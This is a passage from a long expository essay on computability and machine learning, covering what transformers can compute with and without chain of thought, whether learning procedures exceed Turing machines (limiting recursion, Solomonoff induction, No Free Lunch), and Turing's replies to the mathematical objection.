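This is a good reply, because origin matters for some purposes. The weights may not reveal who should answer for a chatbot's mistakes or whose writing went into it, so anyone who wants to know has to look at its history. History is also useful evidence about how a large model will behave on inputs nobody has tested. If it learned almost entirely from English text, one should expect more mistakes in Welsh. But a duplicate whose weights were typed in by hand would make the same mistakes. Classifying by origin therefore supports the claims about authorship and community, but not the claim about power.

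### What a language model can compute

The argument so far sets an upper limit on what trained systems can compute, but it doesn't show how close they come to that limit. Researchers have proved a good deal about how close language models come, under assumptions that vary by theorem.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens through a fixed number of layers and outputs the next token. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. To produce a longer text, the system adds the new token to the sequence and runs the transformer again. The context window is the largest number of tokens the transformer can take in at once.

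*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier results showing that a transformer that has to answer in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and a gate can take a majority vote among its inputs. Intuitively, the limit arises because the number of layers is fixed, so a transformer given a longer input does more work in parallel but takes no more steps in sequence.

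Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps seems to need many steps in a row, as does working out whether you can drive from one place to another through a network of one-way streets. Most complexity theorists believe that these problems lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no choice of weights lets a transformer solve either problem in one pass for inputs of every length, even if the precision of its numbers grows logarithmically with input length.

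A transformer can solve more problems if it writes out enough intermediate steps before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that it can then simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. Each token records one step, and attention looks up what the simulated machine last wrote on the square it is now reading. For an input of length *n*, a number of steps proportional to log *n* adds little. A number proportional to *n* is enough to simulate any finite automaton, a device with finitely many states and no tape, such as one that tracks the cups. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, though Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for that many steps is probably not feasible in practice.

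Their simulation depends on several assumptions. The precision again grows logarithmically, now with the combined length of the input and the written steps, and all of this text must remain in the transformer's context. Attention divides its weight equally among the positions it selects, and no position can attend to itself. The transformer also rescales its internal numbers slightly more generally than usual. The upper limits on what such a transformer can do hold with or without these architectural changes. Later work relaxes the assumption about precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* reports Li and colleagues' result that even with finite precision and a constant number of layers, written steps allow a transformer to solve problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

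*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes these problems as "inherently serial", meaning that working on their parts in parallel can't save much time.

Li and Wang go further by constructing, for any Turing machine, a transformer with a fixed number of parameters, each of fixed precision, that simulates the machine on inputs of any length if the context window is long enough. The window has to grow with the memory that the Turing machine uses, not with its running time. Their construction treats the window as a queue, where each token carries a tape symbol and the machine's state. Each new token joins at one end and the oldest drops out at the other, so the contents of the simulated tape pass through the window repeatedly. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention that picks out only the highest-scoring positions, and the transformer's encoding of relative positions changes by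 an explicit formula as the window grows.

A single transformer of this kind can compute any computable function if the machine it simulates is universal and its prompt describes the right Turing machine. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes constant-size transformers that do some of the computation in internal loops instead of written tokens, and extends the construction to softmax, the smoother form of attention that real models use. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also uses softmax. The precision its constructions need grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the run's length, so squaring that length adds roughly a constant number of bits.

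Cui and colleagues object to a common reading of such theorems. If the window or the precision has to grow with the input, the theorem is about a family of transformers, one for each length, and not about any released model. They include Li and Wang's result here because its window grows. A released model has a fixed window, so when the text gets too long, another part of the system, which they call the context manager, has to decide which tokens go into the window. They prove that the power of the whole system depends on this part.

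Suppose that when the window fills up, the model replaces its contents with a short summary and carries on, as some coding assistants do. The window is finite and there are finitely many tokens, so the system has finitely many configurations and is no more powerful than a finite automaton. It can't check whether strings of arbitrary length read the same backwards, or whether binary sums of arbitrary length are right. There are so many configurations, though, that this limit may never matter in practice. If the system instead drops a token from the front of the text and adds the new one at the back, it has the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input.

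The system can have the full power of a Turing machine only if its memory can grow without limit. Schuurmans connected the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory through simple text-matching routines, which he kept too weak to do the computation themselves. He left the model's weights unchanged and wrote prompts for a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, then checked that the model gave the right result in each of the 29 cases that could arise. The model was brittle, and he had to rewrite the prompts without "else" because he couldn't get it to handle "if, then, else" reliably.

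Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did not use the separate memory. They used a system of 2,027 rules that simulates the same universal machine on a single string of symbols. Each rule looks at the first two symbols, deletes the first, and adds one or two at the end. They found a prompt that got Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 to apply every rule correctly. Only 16 of the rules add two symbols, but without them the string could never grow, and the system's memory would be limited to the length of its input.

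This proof is partly an experiment. One check per rule is enough only if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so Schuurmans and colleagues set it to choose the most probable token every time and fixed all the random seeds. They describe the model as unaided, which is a little generous because something outside it has to store the string and move the window. Any computer needs similar support, since a processor without memory is also a finite automaton and a Turing machine without its tape is only a table of rules.

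| Result | What grows or comes from outside | Resulting power |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, immediate answer | precision, window | at most TC⁰ |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, polynomially many written steps | precision, window, steps | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Li and Wang | window, steps | a Turing machine with memory proportional to the window |
| Cui and colleagues, summaries | steps | at most a finite automaton |
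| Cui and colleagues, text as a queue | queue as long as the input, steps | a Turing machine with memory proportional to the input |
| Schuurmans | external memory, steps | a universal machine |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | the string, steps | a universal machine |

None of these systems can compute anything that a Turing machine can't, and several can compute much less. A system can also easily be made universal in ways that reveal little about the model. Cui and colleagues note that if the context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does, meaning it can compute every computable function.

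### What an architecture can express and what training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal, like Li and Wang, choose the weights for their constructions themselves, so their proofs show that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. The perceptron shows how training can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist.

No perceptron of this kind can compute "exclusive or", which Turing's B-type networks could not compute either. For 01 and 10 to give 1, *bias* + *w2* and *bias* + *w1* must both be above 0, so their sum, 2 × *bias* + *w1* + *w2*, must be above 0. For 00 and 11 to give 0, *bias* and *bias* + *w1* + *w2* must both be at most 0, so the same sum must be at most 0. No weights satisfy both conditions, so training cannot find weights that work.

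Suitable weights do exist for OR, but training can fail to find them. Suppose the teacher never shows the case 00. The rule makes one update, at 01, and reaches (1, 0, 1). These weights are right for every case the teacher does show, so training ends there, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 for 00.

Bishop quotes a similar warning about deep networks from the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet thinks that for most tasks, either no network of practical size solves the task, or one exists but "it may not be learnable". Li and Wang remark that a constant-size transformer could in principle run Leonid Levin's universal search, a procedure that solves any search problem as fast as the best possible program for it, up to a constant factor. Their proof gives no reason to think that training on text would produce such a transformer.

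*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reaches more negative conclusions. It considers inputs of unlimited length and finds that rounding errors prevent finite-precision transformers from reproducing some Turing machines, including one for arithmetic. It also finds that random training has zero probability of producing a transformer that succeeds with a limited chain of thought. The apparent conflict with Li and Wang's theorem probably comes from different assumptions, since Li and Wang choose the weights by hand, allow very long chains of thought, and use a form of attention that doesn't blur as the text gets longer. The 2026 paper does find that an agent combining a finite-precision transformer with modules for memory and carrying out actions is Turing-complete.

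Schuurmans and colleagues tested a model that Google had already trained, so they avoid the question of whether training could find the weights. They end with a conjecture they call extreme, that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer before any training, and that training on human text only makes its behaviour understandable to people. If this is true, training adds nothing to what a language model can compute, but they haven't been able to prove or refute it.

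## Whether learning can solve problems that no program solves

Edmonds and Gershenson think that learning adds computational power, and the proof they offer is the most direct argument for that claim.

They find no agreed definition of learning, so they define one kind, which they call an adequate incremental learner. This is a program that keeps changing a set of data, the model, as it receives information about a target outside itself. No change may make the model worse, and after a finite number of changes the model must be as good as it can get. The perceptron that learned OR fits this definition if the model is judged by how many cases it gets right. It gets one right at the start, three after each of its first three updates, and all four after the last.

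The definition requires neither that the learner halt nor that anyone be able to tell when the model has stopped improving, and the proof depends on both omissions.

### A table of halting questions

All possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, and so can their inputs. The limited halting problem *H(n)* is to determine whether each of the first *n* programs halts on each of the first *n* inputs. The solution is an *n*-by-*n* table with a 1 where the program halts and a 0 where it never does.

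For *n* = 3 the table has nine entries, so there are 512 possible tables. One of them is right, and a program that prints it solves *H(3)*. The same argument shows that every *H(n)* is computable, but someone still has to find the right table.

Edmonds and Gershenson's learner looks for it like this:

1. Fill the table with zeros and set the step limit *s* to 1.
2. Run each program on each input for *s* steps. If it halts, change that entry to 1.
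3. Raise *s* by 1 and go back to the second instruction.

A program that halts stops after finitely many steps, so its entry eventually becomes 1. The entry for a program that never halts stays at 0. No entry changes back from 1 to 0, so the table never gets worse. Once *s* reaches the running time of the slowest halting program, the table is correct and no longer changes.

Suppose that program 1 halts at once on every input. Program 2 halts at once on input 2 but loops forever on inputs 1 and 3. Program 3 halts after 1,000 steps on input 1, 2,000 on input 2, 3,000 on input 3, and so on. Each group of digits below gives one program's entries for inputs 1, 2 and 3 at the step limit shown at the top.

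| Program | 10 steps | 2,500 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |

At 2,500 steps the table contains three zeros. The zero for program 3 on input 3 will change 500 steps later, and the two for program 2 are permanent. Somebody watching the table can't tell which zero will change, because in all three cases the program has not halted yet. They could tell by reading these programs, since they are simple. But no method of reading programs works for every program, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

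To know when the table is finished, the observer needs only the number of 1s it will contain, which for *n* = 3 is between 0 and 9. If somebody told the observer that there will be seven, the observer could wait for the seventh 1, which appears at 3,000 steps, and know that the other two entries will stay at 0. No program can supply the right number for every *n*, because a program that did could also be used to work out the tables, which no program can do.

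The other half of the proof shows that no program can find the right table for every *n*. Suppose a computable function *f* took any *n* and gave the number of a program that solves *H(n)*. To find out whether program 70 halts on input 12, we would calculate *f(70)*, run the program with that number on the pair (70, 12), and read off a 1 or a 0. The same method would work for any program and input, using the larger of the two numbers as *n*. It would solve the halting problem, so *f* can't be computable.

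The learner reaches the right table for every *n*, which no program that has to halt can do. Edmonds and Gershenson conclude, "Learning is different from computation."

### Halting and settling

Both halves of the proof are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The learner is itself a program that a Turing machine can run forever, so the proof compares Turing machines with other Turing machines under different standards. The learner only has to settle on the right table eventually, while the other programs have to halt with the right table. No program, including the learner, can meet the halting standard, but a program can meet the weaker standard because the learner does.

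Edmonds and Gershenson also describe the learned model as one that no Turing machine can compute. But for any particular *n* the model is a finite table, which they have already said some program implements. No halting machine, however, computes the function that maps every *n* to its table.

A designer could run the same procedure by hand. To solve *H(3)*, she writes down nine zeros, starts the programs, and corrects her table whenever one halts. She has the right table at the same moment as the learner, and neither can announce that it is right. If this counts as learning rather than designing, then learning differs from designing only in letting her revise her answer, and programs can revise answers too.

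The argument began when Edmonds (1999) claimed, in *The Constructability of Artificial Intelligence (as defined by the Turing Test)*, that nobody can construct all Turing machines in a planned way. *Edmonds* (Crisp, 2001), a commentary on that paper, quotes him as saying that every deterministic method of constructing programs has limitations, but that a method with a random "oracle" might succeed where a deterministic one fails. The 2012 learner contains nothing random, so it isn't an example of what he suggested.

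Randomness wouldn't help much. Suppose a method tossed coins and, for every *n*, halted with the right table more than half the time. A program without coins could simulate the method on longer and longer sequences of tosses until one table accounted for more than half of the total probability. That table would be the right one, so the program would halt with the right table for every *n*, which Edmonds and Gershenson have proved impossible.

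Real training stops after finitely many steps. If the learner stops by a rule that a program can apply, it becomes a halting program, and the proof shows that it ends with the wrong table for some *n*. This must happen for infinitely many *n*, because a designer could correct a finite number of wrong tables by hand and so get a program that the proof rules out. In the example, the rule "stop when nothing has changed for 500 steps" would end the training soon after step 500, with all three entries for program 3 wrong. The perceptron could safely stop after a full pass without an update only because it had four cases to get right and had just checked them all.

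A system that keeps learning while in use has no advantage. People act on the answers it gives at the time, and a program can calculate the table at any step from *n* and the number of steps.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* points out that many results in computer science concern learning that is "probably approximately correct". Roughly, after seeing a limited number of examples, the learner must with high probability make few mistakes on new examples of the same sort. This standard is closer to how engineers train and test networks than a requirement of eventual perfection. A program that learns in this way can halt, so the proof does not apply to it.

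Edmonds and Gershenson grant that formalists may be dissatisfied because the Turing machine has to halt and the learner does not, but they say this difference is "at the crux of the matter". For them, a computation is the result that a process delivers, while learning is the process itself. They add in a footnote that each intermediate state of a process is the result of a different computation. On this view, the tables at 2,500 and 3,000 steps are the results of two different computations, neither of which is the learning.

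This use of the word "computation" is consistent, but it separates processes that end from processes that go on, and many that go on have nothing to do with learning. The control program for a lift, for example, is meant to run until somebody switches the lift off. It would be classed with the learner, though it never learns anything. To show that learning machines are more powerful, the proof would have to identify a problem that they can solve and programmed machines can't, and it does not identify one.

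### Computability in the limit

Logicians already had a theory of procedures like this learner. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published two papers on them in March 1965. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considers algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, lets a Turing machine print "yes" and "no" any number of times, provided that it changes its answer only finitely many times and the last answer is right. Putnam (1961) had already circulated the paper as a New York University report under almost the same title.

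An answer is computable in the limit if a never-ending procedure eventually gets it right, without signalling when it has. For halting questions, let *g(i, j, s)* be 1 if program *i* halts on input *j* within *s* steps, and 0 otherwise. A program can calculate *g* for any three numbers. As *s* grows, *g(i, j, s)* settles on the right answer:

*H(i, j)* = lim *g(i, j, s)* as *s* → ∞

Each entry in the learner's table is a value of *g*. In Communications of the ACM, Peter Kugel describes the same procedure in two instructions: output NO, then simulate the program and output YES if it halts. A YES is final, but a NO may later change to YES, so he warns that the NO answers are useless for finding faults in programs.

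Putnam showed that, with a fixed limit on how many times they can change their answer, such procedures can settle exactly those questions that can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from questions about whether some search ever succeeds. One example is whether a program halts on input 1 but not on input 2. The procedure starts with "no", switches to "yes" if the program halts on input 1, and returns to "no" for good if it halts on input 2.

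With no fixed limit on how often they can change their answer, trial-and-error procedures can settle exactly the questions that an ordinary program could decide if it were given correct answers to all halting questions. They can therefore settle questions that no halting program can, but, as Putnam puts it, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer."

Some questions are out of reach even for trial and error, such as whether a program halts on every possible input. A procedure could output "yes" each time the program halts on the next input and "no" while it waits for the one after that. If the program always halts, these answers alternate forever, and no other procedure works for all programs. Settling the question requires taking a limit twice, first to find out whether the program halts on all inputs up to *m*, and then to find out whether that answer stays "yes" as *m* grows.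 *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) shows that repeating the limit a finite number of times gives every arithmetical function, meaning every function definable with addition, multiplication, and statements about all numbers or some number.

So Edmonds and Gershenson's learner falls within the theory of Turing machines, one level above programs that halt, because it reaches its answers in the limit.

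There is nonetheless a good reason to connect limits with learning. Kugel imagines a system learning the made-up word "gleek" from examples. It is told that 2, 4 and 6 are gleeks and that 1, 3 and 5 are not. The obvious guess is that gleeks are the even numbers, but the even numbers below 8 also fit. If the system may give only one answer for these six examples, it will be wrong whenever the word's actual meaning is a different rule that fits them. If it may revise its answer, it can go down a list of candidate programs and always output the first one that fits everything it has seen. As long as the list contains a correct program and every program on it always gives an answer, the system eventually reaches a correct one and stays with it.

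However, no program can list all the programs that always give an answer without also including some that don't, and the system can get stuck on one of those. Going through a long list blindly is also impractically slow.

The learner of gleeks is uncertain because more examples may come, and the learner of halting tables is uncertain because more computation steps may come. The mathematics in the two *Journal of Symbolic Logic* papers is the same for both cases. Kevin Kelly's *Uncomputability* (2004) develops this comparison between drawing conclusions from experience and watching a computation that might not halt, and credits the basic idea to Putnam and Gold. An ordinary computer can revise its answers in both cases. Kugel agrees, although he calls this going beyond computation. He says computers may already have all the machinery they need, if people let them use it differently.

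### An ideal learner that nobody can build

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction is a stronger case for the view that learning can go beyond what programs do. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think that notions derived from Turing machines explain what learning is, and their main example is Solomonoff's theory. Edmonds and Gershenson, by contrast, say that learning has no general model comparable to the Turing machine. Solomonoff's theory is about predicting a sequence, so it doesn't cover everything they mean by learning, but it is very general.

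Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains one version. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Call a hypothesis *μ* computable if a program can calculate the probability *μ(x)* that it gives to any finite sequence *x*. The ideal predictor gives every computable hypothesis *μᵢ* a positive weight *w(i)*, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and combines them:

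*ξ(x)* = Σ *w(i)* × *μᵢ(x)*

Its probability that the next symbol is 1 is *ξ(x1)* / *ξ(x)*, where *x1* is the sequence *x* followed by a 1.

For example, there might be only two hypotheses, each with weight ½. One is that every symbol is 1, and the other is that a fair coin decides each symbol. Before any symbols arrive, the combined probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.75. After three 1s in a row it is 0.94, and after ten it is 0.9995. If a 0 then arrives, it rules out the first hypothesis, and the probability falls to 0.5.

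When the predictor includes all computable hypotheses, its probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1 if the true source is computable. It also does nearly as well as any computable rival on every sequence. A predictor's loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. However long the sequence gets, the ideal predictor's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most −log *w(i)*, which is one bit for a rival with weight ½.

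But no program can calculate these predictions. Sterkenburg shows this with an argument that Putnam used in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic of induction. For any predictor that a program can calculate, another program can produce a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, this program calculates the predictor's probabilities and outputs a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half.

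For example, a simple predictor calculates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of symbols so far plus two. This starts at ½, so let the first symbol be 0. The probability of a 1 falls to ⅓, so the next symbol is 1. That brings the probability back to ½, and the next symbol is 0 again. The sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This pattern is easy to continue, but the predictor's probabilities only get closer to ½.

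Solomonoff knew that this mixture was not computable, and he proposed other versions. Leonid Levin later made the approach mathematically precise, using probabilities that a program can approximate from below without being able to determine how close the approximation is. Sterkenburg argues that the idea still fails, because a more general form of Putnam's argument applies to it.

The ideal learner therefore does something no halting program can do, but it exists only as a definition. Putnam's argument also counts against the claim about power for machines that people can build. The predictor in the argument may use everything it has seen so far, so it could be a network that updates its weights after every symbol and never stops learning. If a program calculates its predictions, there is still a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

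### No Free Lunch

Edmonds and Gershenson also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. They take these to show that, in the abstract, no learning algorithm is better than any other, and that a learner can outperform others only if it has some prior knowledge of the situations it will meet. They infer that there is no universally best learner and no general intelligence, whereas there is a universal machine for computation.

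For example, the three cases that the perceptron saw leave two possible targets, one that gives 0 for the unseen case 00 and one that gives 1. Whichever value a learner guesses for 00, it is right about one target and wrong about the other, so it is right half the time if both targets count equally. Adding more inputs and more unseen cases doesn't change this average, as long as all possible targets still count equally.

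That proviso is strong, because most of the possible targets have no pattern at all, and a learner that does well on patterns does worse mainly on targets that people seldom care about. Sterkenburg points out that an exact theorem of this kind needs a specified learning problem and a definition of success, and that a free lunch may exist under sufficiently weak definitions. He accepts the basic lesson that a learner needs assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. Solomonoff's theory also relies on such an assumption, since its predictions are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities only if the source is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered" by the same restrictions as statisticians.

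The theorems compare learning algorithms with each other. A universal machine can run any of those algorithms, but that doesn't mean it can pick the right program from incomplete evidence. The theorems would hold even if every learner were a Turing machine, so they don't show that learning differs from computation.

The theorems do support Edmonds and Gershenson's view that a machine needs knowledge of the particular world it will work in. But they don't require this knowledge to come from growing into a culture, so a designer who knew enough about that world could put it in by hand.

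## Whether a machine that changes its own rules is one machine

The claim about identity over time runs into a puzzle that Turing raised near the end of his 1950 paper. A machine's rules should fix how it will react to anything that happens to it. They must then already cover everything that teaching could do to it, so it is hard to see how learning could change them. Turing accepted that rules of this kind never change. He replied that the rules which do change in learning are less pretentious ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He didn't spell the parallel out. Presumably he meant that ordinary laws come and go while the Constitution fixes how Congress makes them. (The Constitution can change too, but only by a procedure that it lays down.)

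The perceptron that learned OR has both fixed and temporary rules. Its formula and learning rule stay the same throughout training. Each setting of the bias and weights amounts to another rule for answering, which lasts only until the next correction.

| Bias, *w1*, *w2* | Rule for answering | In force |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | always 0 | cases 1 and 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | always 1 | cases 3 to 5 |
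| (0, 0, 1) | copy *x2* | cases 6 and 7 |
| (1, 1, 1) | always 1 | cases 8 and 9 |
| (0, 1, 1) | OR | from case 10 on |

Once the teacher has supplied the cases, the permanent rules determine when each temporary rule ends and what replaces it.

Turing's description of a digital computer shows how a machine can rewrite its own instructions. The computer keeps its instructions in its store as numbers, and a part called the control carries them out in order. In his example, 6809430217 means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302", with 17 standing for the operation. Because the instruction is itself a number, another instruction can add 1,000,000 to it, making it 6810430217, which refers to position 6810 instead. By repeating these two instructions, the machine can add up a list of numbers, while the control works in the same way throughout.

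In a lecture in February 1947, Turing said that a machine could learn from experience by altering its own instructions, which might in time change "out of all recognition". Jack Copeland's edition of his papers, *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes the passage and counts machines by their instruction tables: "different instruction table, different Turing machine".

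If each set of rules counts as a separate machine, the perceptron was four machines in turn, one of them twice. If the bias and weights are data on a tape, it was one machine. Both descriptions imply the same answers, so no test of its behaviour can decide between them. Programs that do not learn can also rewrite their instructions, as the program that adds up a list does at every step.

Edmonds and Gershenson refuse to describe a machine that changes its own rules as one machine because nobody defines the changes beforehand. But a learning rule defines the change for every example that could arrive. It doesn't specify which examples will arrive, just as the adding machine's table doesn't specify which numbers somebody will write on its tape.

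Whether we count a machine that changes its own rules as one machine or a series of machines would matter more if a series could do something that no single machine can. Turing took this possibility seriously because of an argument against machine intelligence.

### The mathematical objection

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing's results imply a similar limit for machines that answer questions. According to what Turing called the mathematical objection, human intelligence has no such limit, so no machine can equal it.

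The questions that a machine cannot answer correctly concern a second machine with "a certain comparatively simple relation" to it. Suppose machine M answers yes-or-no questions and is never wrong, though it may run forever without answering. Somebody who has M's rules can build a machine K that contains them, along with a description of K itself. Given any question, K runs M on the question "Will K ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" If M answers, K gives the opposite answer.

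Either answer from M would be wrong, and M is never wrong, so it doesn't answer. K therefore waits forever and never outputs "Yes". We can work out from this that the right answer is "No", but M can't.

Turing admitted that this gives us a feeling of superiority, but he didn't think it mattered much. Nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and we give too many wrong answers ourselves to gloat. Besides, we outdo only one machine at a time. He wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but there might also be other machines cleverer than those people, and so on.

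The reasoning behind the victory also has a gap, because it relied on M never being wrong. We might be able to prove that for a small machine, but perhaps nobody could prove it for a machine as complicated as a mathematician's brain. Gödel allowed for this in a 1972 note that Copeland quotes. He thought that, for all anyone had proved, there might be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it was equivalent, or even that its theorems about numbers were all correct.

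Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer can match human insight. Copeland notes that Penrose admits in *Shadows of the Mind* that the argument works almost unchanged against oracle machines. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with a black box that supplies the values of some function no Turing machine can compute, such as the answers to all halting questions. The argument carries over because, in the example above, if M has such a box, K can have one too, and M still fails on the question about K. Penrose called the result "rather alarming", since it seemed to put the mind beyond every level of oracle machine. Because his argument rules out any definite device, however powerful, it shows little about computers in particular.

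### A series of cleverer machines

To illustrate Turing's remark about cleverer machines, let M′ be M with one extra rule, which gives the answer "No" to the question about K. M′ is still never wrong, and it answers a question that M can't. But M′ can't answer the corresponding question about its own K′, so we need another machine, M″, and so on.

Copeland finds this idea in letters that Turing wrote around 1940 to the mathematician Max Newman. Newman had suggested that formal mathematics is about finding proofs that a machine can check. Turing replied that there are some problems that any single fixed machine will never solve. But with several machines, each allowing a different set of proofs, one can bring what is provable closer to what is true by choosing a better machine. He added that this choice takes intuition, though the rest of the process is mechanical.

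Turing had made a related remark in 1936 about the sequence whose *n*th digit is 1 if machine number *n* keeps printing digits forever and 0 if it doesn't. No machine computes the whole sequence. Turing said that, as far as anyone knew, people might still be able to calculate as many of its digits as they liked, provided that they found an essentially new method whenever the old one could produce no more. Edmonds and Gershenson's finite halting tables are similar in that each table can be produced by some program, but no single program produces them all.

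Copeland draws what he calls the multi-machine picture of mind from these passages and Turing's later writing on learning. In this picture, each stage in a mind's development is equivalent to a different Turing machine. If Gödel's theorem shows that a mathematician isn't equivalent to machine M, that may only mean that she is now equivalent to another machine, M′. This is a good answer to the mathematical objection as far as it goes, since it allows a mind to be a machine at every moment.

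A single machine might still be able to do everything the series does. Gödel discussed a race of theorem-proving machines that improve over time. Copeland quotes him as saying that a single machine can do the work of them all if they develop according to a mechanical plan.

The series M, M′, M″ meets this condition. A program can write out K from the rules of M, add the missing answer to get M′, and repeat. One machine can therefore generate the whole series and answer every question that any member answers. That machine has its own K, which it cannot answer. One could add that answer too and start a new series. Turing's ordinal logics of the late 1930s are progressions of this sort, in which each system of logic includes more than the ones before. But whenever a mechanical plan governs how the series continues, Gödel's condition applies again.

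A chain of Turing machines can do more than its first machine, but if a program decides which machine runs next, the whole chain is also a Turing machine. *Putting Natural Time into Science* (2019) overlooks this when it describes Turing's idea as chaining machines together so that different algorithms run one after another, "thus overcoming some of the limitations of the simple Turing machine".

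It is harder to say whether a mathematician's development follows a mechanical plan. Gödel thought the answer depends on whether David Hilbert was right that the human mind can, in principle, settle every mathematical question, a belief Copeland calls rationalistic optimism. If Hilbert was right, even if only about an idealised community of mathematicians with unlimited time and paper, then no program could generate the series of their methods, because one machine could then settle every question about whole numbers, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Copeland leaves open whether some version of the belief is true. Turing seems to have had some sympathy with it, but that isn't evidence for it. Nor can the record of mathematics so far show that the development isn't mechanical, because the record is finite and some program would reproduce any finite record.

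### Whether chance could break the plan

Copeland notes that Gödel didn't say what would make the plan non-mechanical. Turing had recommended including a random element in learning machines, so Copeland guesses that Turing would have replied that the uncomputability comes from randomness.

An endless series of fair coin tosses has probability 1 of giving an uncomputable sequence, one that no program prints. For any program that prints 0s and 1s forever, the chance that the coin matches it for *n* tosses is 1 in 2 to the power *n*. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chance of matching the program forever is zero. Because one can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, the chances of matching each of them add up to zero. A machine that wrote each toss into its own instructions would almost surely go through an uncomputable series of stages.

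*Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, 1956) showed that a fair coin doesn't let a machine compute any particular function that is otherwise uncomputable. If the machine is right more than half the time, a program without a coin can simulate all the possible tosses and take the majority answer.

The result also holds when success is much rarer. Suppose a machine with a coin has one chance in a thousand of printing a particular infinite sequence correctly in full. A theorem about probability guarantees that after some finite run of opening tosses, the chance of success is more than half. A program with those tosses written into it can find each term of the sequence by taking the majority result over all possible later tosses. This program doesn't need a coin, so the sequence is computable, even if nobody knows which opening tosses to use.

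This counts heavily against the guess that Copeland offers on Turing's behalf. If mathematicians can settle every question, their answers include Turing's sequence from 1936, which is one particular uncomputable sequence. A mechanical plan with a fair coin added has probability zero of getting all of it right. Randomness can make the series of stages uncomputable, but almost never in the way that rationalistic optimism requires. (A coin whose bias was itself an uncomputable number would be another matter, because a machine could estimate the bias from enough tosses. It would then be getting information from outside.)

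Turing's own reasons for the random element were practical. His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random. Random picking removes the need to keep track of which numbers have been tried, but it may repeat some. He thought it the better method for learning, where many forms of behaviour would satisfy the teacher. It is slower on his own example, where the only solution is 81. The systematic search reaches 81 on its 31st try, while random picking from the 149 candidates takes 149 tries on average. He also noted that the digits of π can have a similar effect to a random element. A program can calculate those digits, so he can hardly have valued the random element for being uncomputable.

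Turing also wanted the learner to make mistakes. In 1948 he had said that the limit on machines holds provided that one won't tolerate an occasional wrong result. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* tries to rule out this exception by modelling the mistakes as those of a probabilistic machine, whose output is correct only with a certain probability, and finds that the same uncomputability still arises.

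That covers machines that give one final answer and are sometimes wrong, but not a learner that corrects itself later. In his 1947 lecture Turing said that a mathematician who keeps finding new methods of proof "ought eventually to be able to reach a decision about any given formula" in certain systems of logic. Trial and error can do this in one sense, as it can for halting questions. A program with one fixed table of rules can answer "unprovable" until it finds a proof, and it ends up right about every formula, though it can't announce that an "unprovable" is final. A mathematician who knew that her decision was final would be doing more than this program.

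### What Turing meant by learning

Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant learning to be his answer to the mathematical objection. Copeland thinks he did, and credits Gualtiero Piccinini's 2003 paper on the objection with showing how much Turing relied on machines changing their instructions. In *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (2008), Abramson finds Turing's replies to the mathematical objection straightforward, and instead connects the learning machines with Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

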